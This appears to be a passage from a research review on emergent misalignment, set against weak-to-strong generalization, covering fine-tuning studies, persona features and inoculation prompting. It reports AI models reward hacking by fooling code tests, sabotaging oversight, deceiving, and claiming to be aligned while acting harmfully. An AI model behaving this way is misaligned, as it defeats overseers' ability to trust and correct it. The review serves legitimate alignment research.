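The training data behind emergent misalignment are consistently bad, so a model that averages over the insecure-code replies has no scattered errors to filter out and learns to write security holes. If we treated these replies as flawed labels for good code, the error rate would be 100%, whereas Lang and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the labels in each class are wrong.

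The misfit bound doesn't help explain emergent misalignment either. It compares a student with its teacher on the same kind of question, but emergent misalignment appears on questions with no answers in the training data.

The closest parallel to emergent misalignment is the film-review student's success on reviews that the rule hadn't labelled. There, though, neighbouring examples were paraphrases of each other, whereas a test question about ruling the world doesn't paraphrase a training request to copy a file. The harmless secure-code control used the same requests, so their similarity to the test questions can't explain the misalignment, which must depend on what the model learned from the replies.

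## The view that emergent misalignment follows similarity to the training data

Fine-tuning usually changes a model most on inputs that resemble its training examples. If emergent misalignment is a case of this, we can explain it without supposing that training selects a concept of harm. On this view, the model learns to give bad replies to certain requests, and it also gives bad replies to other requests to the extent that it represents them similarly.

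A single linear layer, which multiplies activations by a matrix of weights, shows how this could work. For training example *i*, let *h*ᵢ be the activations on the request and *u*ᵢ the change in the layer's output that would make the training reply more probable. One step of gradient descent with step size η adds η Σᵢ *u*ᵢ*h*ᵢᵀ to the weights. On a new prompt with activations *h*, the output then changes by

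η Σᵢ *u*ᵢ (*h*ᵢ · *h*)

Each example therefore affects the new prompt in proportion to their overlap. If all *n* replies push in the same direction *u*, the change is η*n* · *u* (*m* · *h*), where *m*, the centre of the training data, is the average of the training activations. This is only a sketch, because a language model has many layers and trains for many steps, but it gives a reason to expect bad behaviour to fade with distance from the centre and to reach any prompt that overlaps with the centre even slightly.

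### Distance before training and harm after it

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* tests this prediction on 12 combinations of models and harmful datasets. The models had 14 to 32 billion parameters, and the datasets contained insecure code or bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports. To find test prompts that leave room for a harmful answer, the team sampled 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and instructed a small Qwen model to answer them as an evil assistant. They kept the 822 prompts whose answers GPT-5.4 scored above 50 out of 100 for harm.

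They then recorded activations on these prompts and on the training requests before any harmful fine-tuning. The paper calls the models at this stage "base models", though most had already been through assistant training. The distance of a prompt from the training data was

1 − cos(*h*, *m*)

which is 0 when the prompt's activations point in the same direction as the centre. After the harmful fine-tuning, the team sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20 and averaged the harm scores in each group. Groups further from the training data had lower scores. The average Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.73. Before the harmful fine-tuning it was only −0.07, so the pattern doesn't come from some prompts attracting bad answers from every model.

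The figure of −0.73 describes groups of prompts, however, and averaging hides the scatter between individual prompts. If harm falls linearly with distance and the rest of the variation is independent between prompts, the team's average linear correlation of −0.72 between groups of 20 would correspond to about −0.22 between individual prompts, and distance would explain about 5% of the variation in harm. Some of the remaining scatter is probably scoring error. On 200 answers that the team scored by hand, the correlation between the human and automated scores was only a moderate 0.60.

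The team also reported the correlation at the best layer for each model, though it was negative across many layers. For the three advice datasets, prompts close to the training data tended to be more open-ended, so distance may partly measure how easily a prompt allows a harmful answer. The insecure-code results didn't have this problem. In Gemma trained on insecure code, using straight-line distance reversed the sign of the correlation, because that measure mostly tracked the length of the activations instead of their direction.

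Zhang and colleagues' results independently support part of this account. They measured how much of each test prompt's activations lay within the main directions of the training prompts' activations. The greater this overlap, the more closely the change in the test prompt's activations resembled the changes for the training prompts. In a middle layer, overlap accounted for up to 84% of the variation in this resemblance, compared with about 3% for random directions. In the last layer, it accounted for only about a quarter. These figures concern changes in activations, which can be similar without being harmful.

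### Format, directions and prompted villains

If similarity controls the spread of harm, the format of the training data should matter as well as its content. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* rewrites bad medical advice as coding tasks, so that a question about who can donate blood becomes a request for a function that decides it. It does the same with a dataset of odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and turns insecure code into advice. The code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice versions.

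This is what we'd expect if ordinary questions resemble requests for advice more than they resemble coding tasks. But the one-mechanism view can also explain it, because dangerous advice to a person is clearer evidence of bad character than a wrong rule inside a function, which might be a bug. The content also wasn't always identical. In the published example of insecure code rewritten as advice, the assistant dismisses the safer version as "unnecessary fussiness", while the original reply contains only the flawed code. On average, almost half of the effect remained after the change of format.

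The team also challenged Soligo and colleagues' claim, based on models trained on bad advice, that different harmful datasets produce the same misalignment direction. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the directions from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the medical-advice direction from the medical model reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3%.

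That is good evidence against a single direction that works for every dataset. It is weaker evidence against a shared concept, because a direction calculated from average differences between answers also captures their style and subject, and models trained on code sometimes answer in code. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature became more active after training on either insecure code or bad advice. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned open models and returned misaligned models to near their original rates. Two models could share such a feature even if their average differences point in different directions.

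In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared components instead of shared directions. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They then ranked 368 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, by how far each pushed the original model towards the misalignment direction. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three fine-tuned models.

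Restoring the original outputs of the top five heads cut misaligned answers from 51% to 13% in the finance model, from 42% to 11% in the sports model and from 39% to 23% in the medical model. Restoring random heads in the same layers had little effect. The test used only nine prompts. All three datasets also consisted of advice, so we would also expect the models to have much in common if misalignment follows similarity to the training data. Including a fourth model trained on insecure code would have made the test more informative.

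*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* also compares fine-tuned models with models that were only prompted to behave badly. The team reasons that if fine-tuning on insecure code gives a model a general evil persona, its behaviour should resemble that of a model told to be evil. Across four models, the average correlation between distance and harm was −0.75 after fine-tuning, −0.08 with an instruction to be evil and +0.43 with eight evil answers in the prompt.

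The correlation averaged −0.08 but varied widely between models. With the evil instruction, it was −0.66 for Olmo, almost the same as after fine-tuning, but +0.69 for Gemma. Prompted personas can therefore produce strong correlations with distance, but the direction varies between models. The comparison also relies on the assumption that a learned persona would affect every subject equally. An instruction is present in every prompt, whereas fine-tuning might produce a persona that appears more readily on prompts like the training data.

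*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* raises a more direct problem for the idea of one evil persona. The paper studies versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on six harmful domains. Some behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, but others behaved harmfully while identifying as aligned AI systems. The models would have learned different personas even if those that claimed to be aligned were being deceptive.

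### Is it only the loss of safety training?

Another explanation is that safety training suppresses bad behaviour a model learned in pretraining, and further fine-tuning wears that training away. This requires neither similarity to the training data nor the selection of a harmful concept. Giordani (2025) argues for it in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* by comparing the base, assistant and insecure-code versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. In one test, he measured the probability of a reply in which the AI wishes it could kill humans who are dangerous to it. The base and insecure-code models gave it similar probabilities, both much higher than the assistant model's. After the words "I wish I could", the assistant model strongly favoured continuations such as "help", while the other two spread their predictions more widely, including to "control" and "erase".

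Giordani also compared the gradients from training on insecure code with those from training on the same code in an educational context. After he subtracted an average, the two sets of gradients often pointed in unrelated or opposite directions. This may be partly an effect of the subtraction, because subtracting an average taken over both sets would put the two groups on opposite sides of zero even if the original gradients were nearly identical. Nadaf found only a small difference between the first training steps on the two datasets, so the original gradients may well be nearly identical.

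The best evidence against the safety-erosion explanation comes from models without safety training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. At first it scored 7% for misalignment, and its bad answers were confined to a few narrow areas. Training on incorrect advice made it about as broadly misaligned as the safety-trained version given the same training. In the reinforcement learning experiments, versions of o3-mini without safety training became more misaligned than the standard model.

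These models had still been trained as helpful assistants, so they might have lost a more general good character. But that can't explain the effect in the base Qwen model, which had no such training.

Erosion may still contribute. Vetter and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas (characters users invent to get round a model's rules) and weakened features for safety and the assistant's identity. Harmless but unusual data can also cause a small amount of misalignment. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on unpopular aesthetic tastes and found misalignment in 5.9% of its coherent answers. A dataset of answers about excrement produced 4.5%. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers from an online forum, even the most upvoted answers caused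 some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted ones caused more. An experiment that reports a rate of 5% after harmful training therefore needs a control with equally unusual harmless data.

### How evaluations overcount misalignment

Some answers counted as emergent misalignment may only be the trained behaviour in a new context. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, give the example of a model trained on risky financial advice. It might give bad answers to financial questions, or answer an open question such as "What is your wish?" with financial advice. They argue that neither is emergent misalignment, which requires something broader, such as hostility to humans across many subjects.

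They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on ordinary datasets and found that the judge, given the usual prompt, marked many irrelevant answers as misaligned. These included fictional rambling, replies in database code and a mistaken answer about electrical outlets that reflected ignorance more than malice. The measured rates of misalignment fell when they described the training data to the judge and told it to look only for general misalignment. In a comment on the post, one of the original emergent-misalignment researchers replied that such errors matter more for comparing the effect's strength than for establishing that it exists.

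The prompts closest to medical training data may be medical, and those closest to insecure code may be requests for code. Bad answers to these prompts would produce part of the correlation between misalignment and similarity to the training data, even without any broad misalignment. Repeating the analysis without prompts from the training subject would show how much of the correlation remains.

Measured misalignment rates also depend on the scoring procedure. Gupta and colleagues got rates from 3.7% to 12.9% for the same set of answers, depending on the judge and on how they treated scores exactly at the threshold. Differences of a few percentage points between papers may therefore mean very little.

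*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* deals with several of these problems at once. Its benchmark excludes test items from the training subject, checks whether fine-tuning has damaged general ability and measures each increase in bad behaviour as a share of the room available:

(new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, scores 0.5. Averaged over eight behaviours and 13 harmful datasets, eight open models scored between 0.001 and 0.565, while the harmless controls stayed near zero. The highest-scoring model also lost some general ability, which may have inflated its score. Still, most of these models clearly show broad misalignment under the stricter count.

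The benchmark also shows differences in behaviour that the rate of misaligned answers to the eight standard questions does not capture. Models trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to those questions, yet their score for discrimination rose by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. These results are hard to explain if fine-tuning only strengthens or weakens a single concept of harm, but several related concepts could explain them about as well as generalization by similarity does.

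### Is distance salience under another name?

A defender of the one-mechanism view could accept the distance results and argue that they support it. The team measured distance in representations that come largely from pretraining, so a prompt "close to the training data" may just be one that activates the same latent concepts as that data.

But distance differs from salience. In the linear sketch, the overlap *m* · *h* determines how strongly training affects a new prompt, while *u* determines what the change is. The published distances depend only on the prompts, so they are the same for insecure code and its harmless control. Distance can help predict where misbehaviour will appear, but it can't explain why a question about ruling the world gets a hostile answer instead of flawed Python.

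Salience is meant to explain *u*, or why replies with security holes push a model towards general harm. The similarity view also requires an explanation for this, and a shared representation of harm is the obvious candidate. The two views therefore conflict only if the similarity view rules out any such representation, or if the one-mechanism view implies that the concept, once selected, applies equally everywhere.

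Stronger versions of the two views make different predictions. If a dominant concept controls the behaviour, a prompt far from the training data should produce harmful answers when it activates the concept, and a nearby prompt that doesn't activate it should not. If similarity controls the behaviour, harm should decrease with distance from the training data, whatever the prompt is about. Group averages can't distinguish these patterns. An average harm score of 30 could come from 20 answers that each score 30, which suggests a gradual effect, or from six that score 100 and 14 that score 0, which suggests an all-or-nothing one.

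In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report a result consistent with misalignment decaying with distance from the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Misaligned answers to the eight standard questions almost disappeared, but they returned on two of the questions when a system prompt made the conversation resemble the original coding data. The result is also consistent with a broad concept that the later training restricted to coding contexts.

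In another result, harm seems to change abruptly rather than gradually with distance from the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* added random tokens (words or fragments of words) to the end of the eight standard questions. This barely changed the meaning, but average harm scores for the same question varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the tokens. Distance from the training data hardly predicted these differences, with correlations between −0.06 and −0.12.

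The team got better predictions by fitting a direction in the original model's activations along which later harm scores rose. Its correlations with harm were between 0.53 and 0.75 for the random tokens, and between 0.33 and 0.42 for the paraphrased questions. Fitting the direction requires scores from the misaligned model, so these predictions could not have been made before training. The result also brings the similarity view closer to the rival latent-concept view, because a direction that already exists in the model and predicts harm is much like a latent concept. The team treats the direction as specific to each dataset, but if the directions fitted after training on code and after training on advice agreed, that would be evidence for a shared concept.

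## The view that a task and a character are different kinds of concept

Weak-to-strong generalization and emergent misalignment could both draw on concepts from pretraining but select different kinds of concept. A student trained on weak labels has to work out what its task is, such as judging whether a statement is true or choosing the best chess move. In the insecure-code experiment, the user's request already makes the task clear, and training determines which character responds, perhaps a careful assistant or a saboteur.

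In the notation of the Bayesian account, the model's answer then depends on two hidden variables, a task *t* and a character *c*:

P(*y* | *x*, examples) = Σₜ Σ꜀ P(*t*, *c* | examples) · P(*y* | *x*, *t*, *c*)

Training on weak labels mostly moves weight between tasks, while training on insecure code mostly moves it between characters. A single learning mechanism can produce both effects if training can change one variable a lot while leaving the other roughly unchanged.

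Some weak-to-strong gains clearly need no character. In *Provable weak-to-strong generalization via benign overfitting*, the inputs are lists of random numbers, so the student has no speaker whose intentions it could infer. It either learns the right classification or ends up guessing. Language models learn from text that people wrote, though, so they might use a character even where a simpler student doesn't.

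Emergent misalignment seems to depend on the speaker. In the experiment on the base Qwen model, misaligned answers were about ten times as common when the training data labelled the writer of the insecure code as an assistant as when it used neutral labels.

### Identical code, different requests

The best-known evidence about intent is the educational control in the original insecure-code study. Betley and colleagues kept every insecure reply but changed the users' messages to ask for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. GPT-4o fine-tuned on this version gave no misaligned answers to the main test questions. If the model had only learned to write security holes, both datasets should have had the same effect.

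The researchers also trained a model to accept harmful requests. It complied with such requests much more often than the insecure-code model, yet behaved better on a range of other alignment tests. Doing harm when asked and doing it without being asked therefore seem to be different traits, as we'd expect if the model learns what kind of assistant would give each reply.

The control has given mixed results. Nadaf found slightly more misalignment after the educational version in a smaller Qwen model. *Conditional misalignment* repeated the training on GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when the researchers wrapped each question in a request for class materials. The wrapper didn't ask for anything bad, and it stated that the answer contained no intentional errors. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same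 wrapper. In GPT-4o, the rate after educational training was only 0.3%. A legitimate reason for the code can therefore prevent the broad change in one model and partly hide it in another.

### Instructions that account for the bad behaviour

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned the educational control into a general method. They added a short instruction to every training example and removed it before testing. GPT-4.1 trained with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" still learned to write insecure code but showed very little broad misalignment.

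With this instruction, the insecure code is openly malicious rather than acceptable, yet the model still behaves well once the instruction is removed. So the training examples don't have to look innocent, as long as something in the prompt explains them. The model can then learn "be evil when told to be evil" without changing its usual character.

The same instruction worked on a dataset of unpopular tastes in art and music, which contains nothing harmful or false. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model nonetheless perceives malign intent in these answers, and that the instruction explains it away. For insecure code, describing the model as one whose code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a similarly worded placebo that mentioned no errors did not, so the content of the instruction matters.

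However, Tan and colleagues got much the same result with behaviour that has little to do with character. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training data included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. An instruction to capitalize had the opposite effect. Language and capitalization have little to do with motives, so sensitivity to instructions is not enough to show that a model is selecting a character.

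Their proposed mechanism is more general. An instruction that makes a reply less surprising leaves less for training to change. If a model gives a reply probability *p*, the loss is −ln *p*, and the pressure to raise that reply's score is proportional to 1 − *p*. If an instruction raises *p* from 0.01 to 0.90, the pressure falls from 0.99 to 0.10, whether the reply is malicious or just written in Spanish. On this account, intent would matter because it affects how probable a reply is, and training would not need a separate process for judging motives.

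### Permission to cheat at Anthropic

A study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (November 2025) tested such instructions in the company's production reinforcement learning. The problem there was reward hacking, in which a model collects its reward without doing the task as intended, for example by fooling the tests that check its code. *Conditional misalignment* describes the design and results:

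1. The researchers added an instruction that made reward hacking acceptable. They used it both when the model produced its answers and when it learned from them.
2. The model reasoned in writing before it answered, throughout training and evaluation.
3. The researchers removed the instruction for the evaluations and used each test's normal prompt.

The instruction reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%. MacDiarmid and colleagues report that the reduction occurred even when the models still learned to hack, so it didn't simply come from less hacking. Anthropic has begun to use the technique in training its Claude models.

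Ordinary safety training with human feedback removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. An instruction that changed the meaning of the cheating during training seems to have been more useful than correcting the model's conversational behavior afterwards.

Another variant of the experiment is harder to explain by intent alone. The researchers rewrote finished episodes so that the prompt permitted hacking, then fine-tuned a model on them. This didn't prevent broad misalignment, even though the prompt gave the same kind of permission as in the successful version. One difference is that in the successful version, the model had itself cheated under that instruction, so the cheating was already fairly probable and training had less to change.

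*Conditional misalignment* tested this explanation with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. The training prompt instructed the model to answer trivia incorrectly and everything else truthfully and helpfully. Training on a model's own wrong answers, rather than another model's, reduced misalignment but didn't eliminate it. When the researchers used the same prompt with the standard questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own wrong answers and 21.6% after training on another model's.

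Written reasoning might reduce misalignment by stating a harmless motive, such as that the user wants a wrong answer as part of a game. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the training prompt fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training data included such reasoning, and to 6.3% when the researchers kept the same answers but removed the reasoning. So about four-fifths of the improvement came from something other than the stated motive, possibly the format of the answers.

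If a model understood permission as a person does, it also shouldn't react to an instruction with the opposite meaning. In one experiment, the training data paired answers that matched Hitler's biography with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The resulting models often called themselves Hitler when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters. Training had apparently tied the persona partly to the wording of the instruction.

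### What sort of character would say this?

Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue most fully that training changes the speaker. Their persona selection model compares a language model to an author, and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. For a training example with input *x* and output *y*, they ask, "What sort of character would say *y* in response to *x*?" They predict that training on the example will make the Assistant more like that character.

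They compare inoculation to a school play. A child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, but a child praised for playing a bully on stage learns to act. The two children may do very similar things, and only the context shows whether the praise was for bullying or for acting.

The distinction between tasks and characters also fits naturally with the idea of an author who has the knowledge and a character who has the motives. Marks and colleagues discuss a story in which someone says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. They explain many of the strange mistakes that assistants make as the second kind of error, which comes from limits of the underlying model rather than traits of the Assistant.

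Weak labels are a problem for this account. A character who gets 40% of yes-or-no questions wrong probably doesn't know the subject well, and an Assistant that became more like that character would give worse answers. That would be supervisor imitation, but students usually end up more accurate than their supervisors. One reply is that a bare "yes" or "no" reveals very little about who wrote it, so training has more effect on the task than on the character.

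A defender of persona selection could instead say that the labels suggest someone honestly trying to answer, and that the student supplies its own knowledge. Somerstep and colleagues' pirate example is similar, since GPT-3.5 adopted the pirate's voice from a prompt but corrected his facts. On this reading, weak-to-strong generalization also involves a character, an honest one that would go unnoticed because the student already had that character.

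Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely personas explain an assistant's behaviour. They leave open whether the underlying model has goals of its own or only simulates the Assistant. The distinction between task and character doesn't depend on the answer, but it requires that the model's knowledge be separable from the character's habits.

### Does stated intent matter for weak labels?

Repeating the educational control with weak labels would directly test whether weak-to-strong generalization involves a character. Two students would train on identical labels. One would be told that the labels came from a small model doing its best, and the other that they came from someone trying to mislead it. If a student only has to identify the task, the description should make little difference to its behaviour on other subjects.

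There is no known weak-to-strong experiment of this kind, though one may exist. *Trust Functions* (2026) reviews methods that filter the labels, combine several supervisors or train a chain of gradually stronger models. As the paper describes them, none of these methods involves telling the student why some labels are wrong. Before training begins, the paper's own method estimates how much to trust the supervisor, which improves the labels without explaining them.

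The closest existing experiment is probably the one in which Burns and colleagues put the supervisor's label in the prompt as someone's opinion. But the student could copy that label, so the experiment can't show whether the student would respond to information about the supervisor's motives.

The two findings appear to differ partly because researchers chose to measure different things. Studies of emergent misalignment vary the intent behind the data and look for changes in character, whereas weak-to-strong studies usually vary the supervisor and measure accuracy on the task. A student could become slightly more careless or deceptive in conversation without any change in its PGR.

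### Wrong answers can change the character

Truthfulness is the hardest case for the distinction, because deciding whether a statement is true is a task but telling the truth is a trait. Marks and colleagues give the example of an assistant that must keep its instructions secret. It could say that it has no instructions or that it can't discuss them. Training it to deny having instructions would teach it to keep the secret, but they expect this would also make the Assistant more willing to lie.

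*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* shows that fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any one of eight subjects, including mathematics and science, was enough to cause broad misalignment. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, which is concerning because a weak supervisor's mistakes are often subtle too.

The proportion of errors doesn't rule out the same effect in weak-to-strong training. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect health advice, 25% incorrect answers were enough to cause some misalignment, and a supervisor that is right 70% of the time is wrong 30% of the time. Insecure code had to make up about 75% of the mixture, so the threshold depends heavily on the data.

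But GPT-4o gave the incorrect answers because the researchers had told it to. A weak supervisor's mistakes are unintentional, so they should be concentrated on questions that are hard for a small model, and they are unlikely to favour dangerous answers over harmless ones. The form of the answer may also matter, because a paragraph of reckless medical advice reveals more about its writer than a wrong choice between two options.

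The paper lists weak supervision among the ways that misalignment could spread in practice, because supervisors who can't detect cheating reward it. In an early test on real coding problems, reward hacking caused no broad misalignment by the paper's main measure, but it did increase deception and sabotage of oversight. A student could learn a bad character from an honest supervisor that rewards cheating by mistake.

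### Honest and deliberate errors at equal accuracy

Two sets of labels can be equally accurate and still suggest very different supervisors. In this invented example, half the questions are easy and half are hard:

| Supervisor | Errors on easy questions | Errors on hard questions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest but weak | 10% | 50% | 70% |
| Capable but deceptive | 50% | 10% | 70% |

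The concept "truth" fits both sets equally well if it predicts only that a label is right 70% of the time. The pattern of errors, however, is strong evidence about the supervisor. For labels from the deceptive supervisor, the average evidence of deception is

½ [0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9)] + ½ [0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5)] ≈ 0.44 nats per label

A full Bayesian learner would need only about 32 labels to overcome million-to-one odds in favour of honesty. It would also need to know which questions were easy, so a strong student might notice deception that looked like noise to a weaker one.

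Comparing noisy labels with deliberately bad ones would therefore be very informative. If tasks and characters are largely separate, the deliberate errors should change the student's behaviour on other subjects while leaving its grasp of the task mostly intact. If neither set of labels changes its behaviour on other subjects, apparent intent matters less than the persona account implies, at least for short labels. If the deliberate errors damage both its behaviour on other subjects and its grasp of the task, the two kinds of concept are harder to separate.

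Burns and colleagues came close to one half of this comparison when they mislabeled the examples that the ceiling model had answered correctly with the most confidence. A capable deceiver might leave a similar pattern of errors. The paper reports how well the students recovered the true answers, which doesn't show whether the students had also become less honest.

Giving the supervisors equal accuracy isn't enough for a fair test, because "wrong on easy questions" may be a simpler rule to learn than an honest supervisor's scattered mistakes. The error-structure view could then explain a fall in the student's accuracy without any change of character. A deceptive student might also give false answers while still representing the true ones. The comparison therefore has to use errors that are equally easy to learn, and a linear probe to check whether the student still represents the true answers.

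## Whether both effects grow with model size, pretraining and data

If salience drives both weak-to-strong generalization and emergent misalignment, whatever makes the relevant concepts more salient should strengthen both. Researchers can't yet adjust salience directly, but they have varied model size, pretraining and the length of fine-tuning. They have nearly always studied one effect at a time, so comparing the two effects means comparing results from different models and scoring methods.

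### Larger students

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, PGR rose with student size on the language tasks and was often above 50% for the largest students. It fell with student size on chess puzzles and stayed low at every size in reward modelling.

PGR can fall even when the student improves, because the ceiling usually rises with model size too. Suppose a supervisor solves 20% of puzzles, a student 30% and the ceiling model 40%, which gives a PGR of 0.5. If a larger student solves 33% and its ceiling is 60%, PGR drops to about 0.33. In the chess experiments, though, accuracy itself levelled off as the students grew, and it may have begun to fall.

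Bootstrapping partly fixed this. The smallest model labels chess puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labels them for a larger one, and so on up to the final student. With two intermediate models, accuracy kept rising with student size. The final student's pretraining was the same with or without bootstrapping, so how much of its chess knowledge it used depended on the labels as well as on the student. Bootstrapping helped only a little on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

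A clearer trend is that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors, even though they had more capacity to learn them and were trained to match every label. Researchers call this inverse scaling because larger models do worse at the task, which here is imitating the supervisor.

The one-mechanism view can explain this trend. If we measure salience by five-shot performance, the truth is much more salient in the largest models, so they should more often learn it instead of imitating the supervisor. But the error-structure view explains the trend about equally well, because a small model's mistakes may be harder to predict for a large model that represents the questions differently.

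The trend may also depend on short training. In *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), GPT-2-XL trained for extra epochs (passes through the data) on labels from the smaller GPT-2-Base. Its accuracy and calibration (how well its confidence matches its accuracy) moved towards those of GPT-2-Base. The paper attributes this to the larger model's greater capacity, which is the opposite of inverse scaling.

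### Emergent misalignment across model sizes

Emergent misalignment doesn't require a very large model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* notes that Turner and colleagues studied models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters and found misalignment rates of up to 40% at 14 billion parameters.

In a much wider comparison, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models from four families on insecure code, and a second copy of each on secure code. The models completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would", and a judge model scored each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how far the insecure copy scored below the secure one in two training runs, for ten of the open models.

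| Model | Parameters (billions) | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 0.33 | −0.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29 |
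| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |

Only Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 had a statistically significant drop in both runs. GPT-4o, which the paper lists at 200 billion parameters based on an outside estimate, dropped by 2.38 points. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67.

This correlation comes mostly from the largest models. Among the nine models with 120 billion parameters or fewer, the correlation in the published scores is only about 0.3, which could easily be chance in such a small group. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that there may be a threshold around 200 billion parameters instead of a steady trend. Models of the same size also differ a lot. DeepSeek-V3.1 dropped about twice as far as its base version, and one of the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models dropped by 1.5 points on average while the other didn't drop.

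No such threshold can apply to every kind of harmful data, given the 40% rate at 14 billion parameters. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became significantly misaligned, and the correlation between misalignment and model size rose to 0.90. Part of this result may reflect the trained behaviour itself, because the test includes sentences about human safety. They also cite work by Chua and colleagues in which training on medical data made about 42% of answers misaligned in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 0–9% in the 8-billion-parameter version.

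By contrast, Minegishi and colleagues' larger Gemma-2 models gave fewer misaligned answers than the smaller ones after training on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein also describe a study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in which the larger ones were less misaligned, though the trend wasn't statistically significant. Very large models seem more susceptible to emergent misalignment, but there is no consistent trend among smaller ones.

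Some of the disagreement may come from the data mixture. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three kinds of bad advice, each mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat. Only one of the six models became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. The paper attributes the scarcity of misalignment to the chat data, but Soligo and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model became broadly misaligned despite an even larger share of good data, so size may have mattered too.

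The one-mechanism view makes no obvious prediction about how the two effects change with model size. A larger model probably has clearer concepts of both general harm and "harmful only in code". In the Bayesian version, the outcome depends on the ratio of the two concepts' priors, which could move either way as models grow. Because of this, and because many abilities improve with size, a rise in both effects would be weaker evidence for a common cause than it first seems.

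### What the model saw in pretraining

Experiments that change pretraining while keeping the model's size fixed are more informative. Yao and colleagues trained checkpoints from different stages of pretraining on weak labels, and found almost no gain with early checkpoints and a clear gain with later ones. No published study appears to have tested emergent misalignment in the same way, so we don't know whether it begins at a similar stage.

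*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the pretraining data across four models. All four became emergently misaligned after narrow harmful training, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. If the prior for a harmful character comes from pretraining text, we might have expected larger differences between them.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, had more control over their four-stage experiment because they invented the language their models learned. Each prompt is a sequence of steps, and each step can be written as any of several short token strings. A "domain" determines which steps can follow one another, and a "task" determines which steps belong in the answer. Every task has two valid answers, such as the last step or the first. The researchers call one "aligned" and the other "misaligned", though neither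 is harmful.

1. Pretrain a small model from scratch on all domains and tasks, with a chosen share of misaligned answers.
2. Fine-tune it to give the aligned answer everywhere.
3. Fine-tune it to give the misaligned answer for one task in one domain.
4. Measure how much more often it gives the misaligned answer in other domains.

The researchers raised the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%. On the easiest task, the spread to other domains stayed between 15% and 18%. On the hardest, it rose from about 7% to 15%, or from 20% to 37% of the rate in the domain used for training. This implies that the rate in the training domain rose only from roughly 35% to 40%, so most of the increase came from wider spread rather than better learning of the narrow behaviour.

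The hard task supports the one-mechanism view, because the misaligned answer spread further when the model had seen more of it in pretraining. The easy task fits that view less well, though the model may already have learned both variants so well at 32.5% that further exposure made no difference. The experiment also raised the share of misaligned answers without specifically favouring "misaligned everywhere" over "misaligned in this domain", so it varied how familiar the behaviour was but may have had little effect on the relative salience of the broad and narrow concepts.

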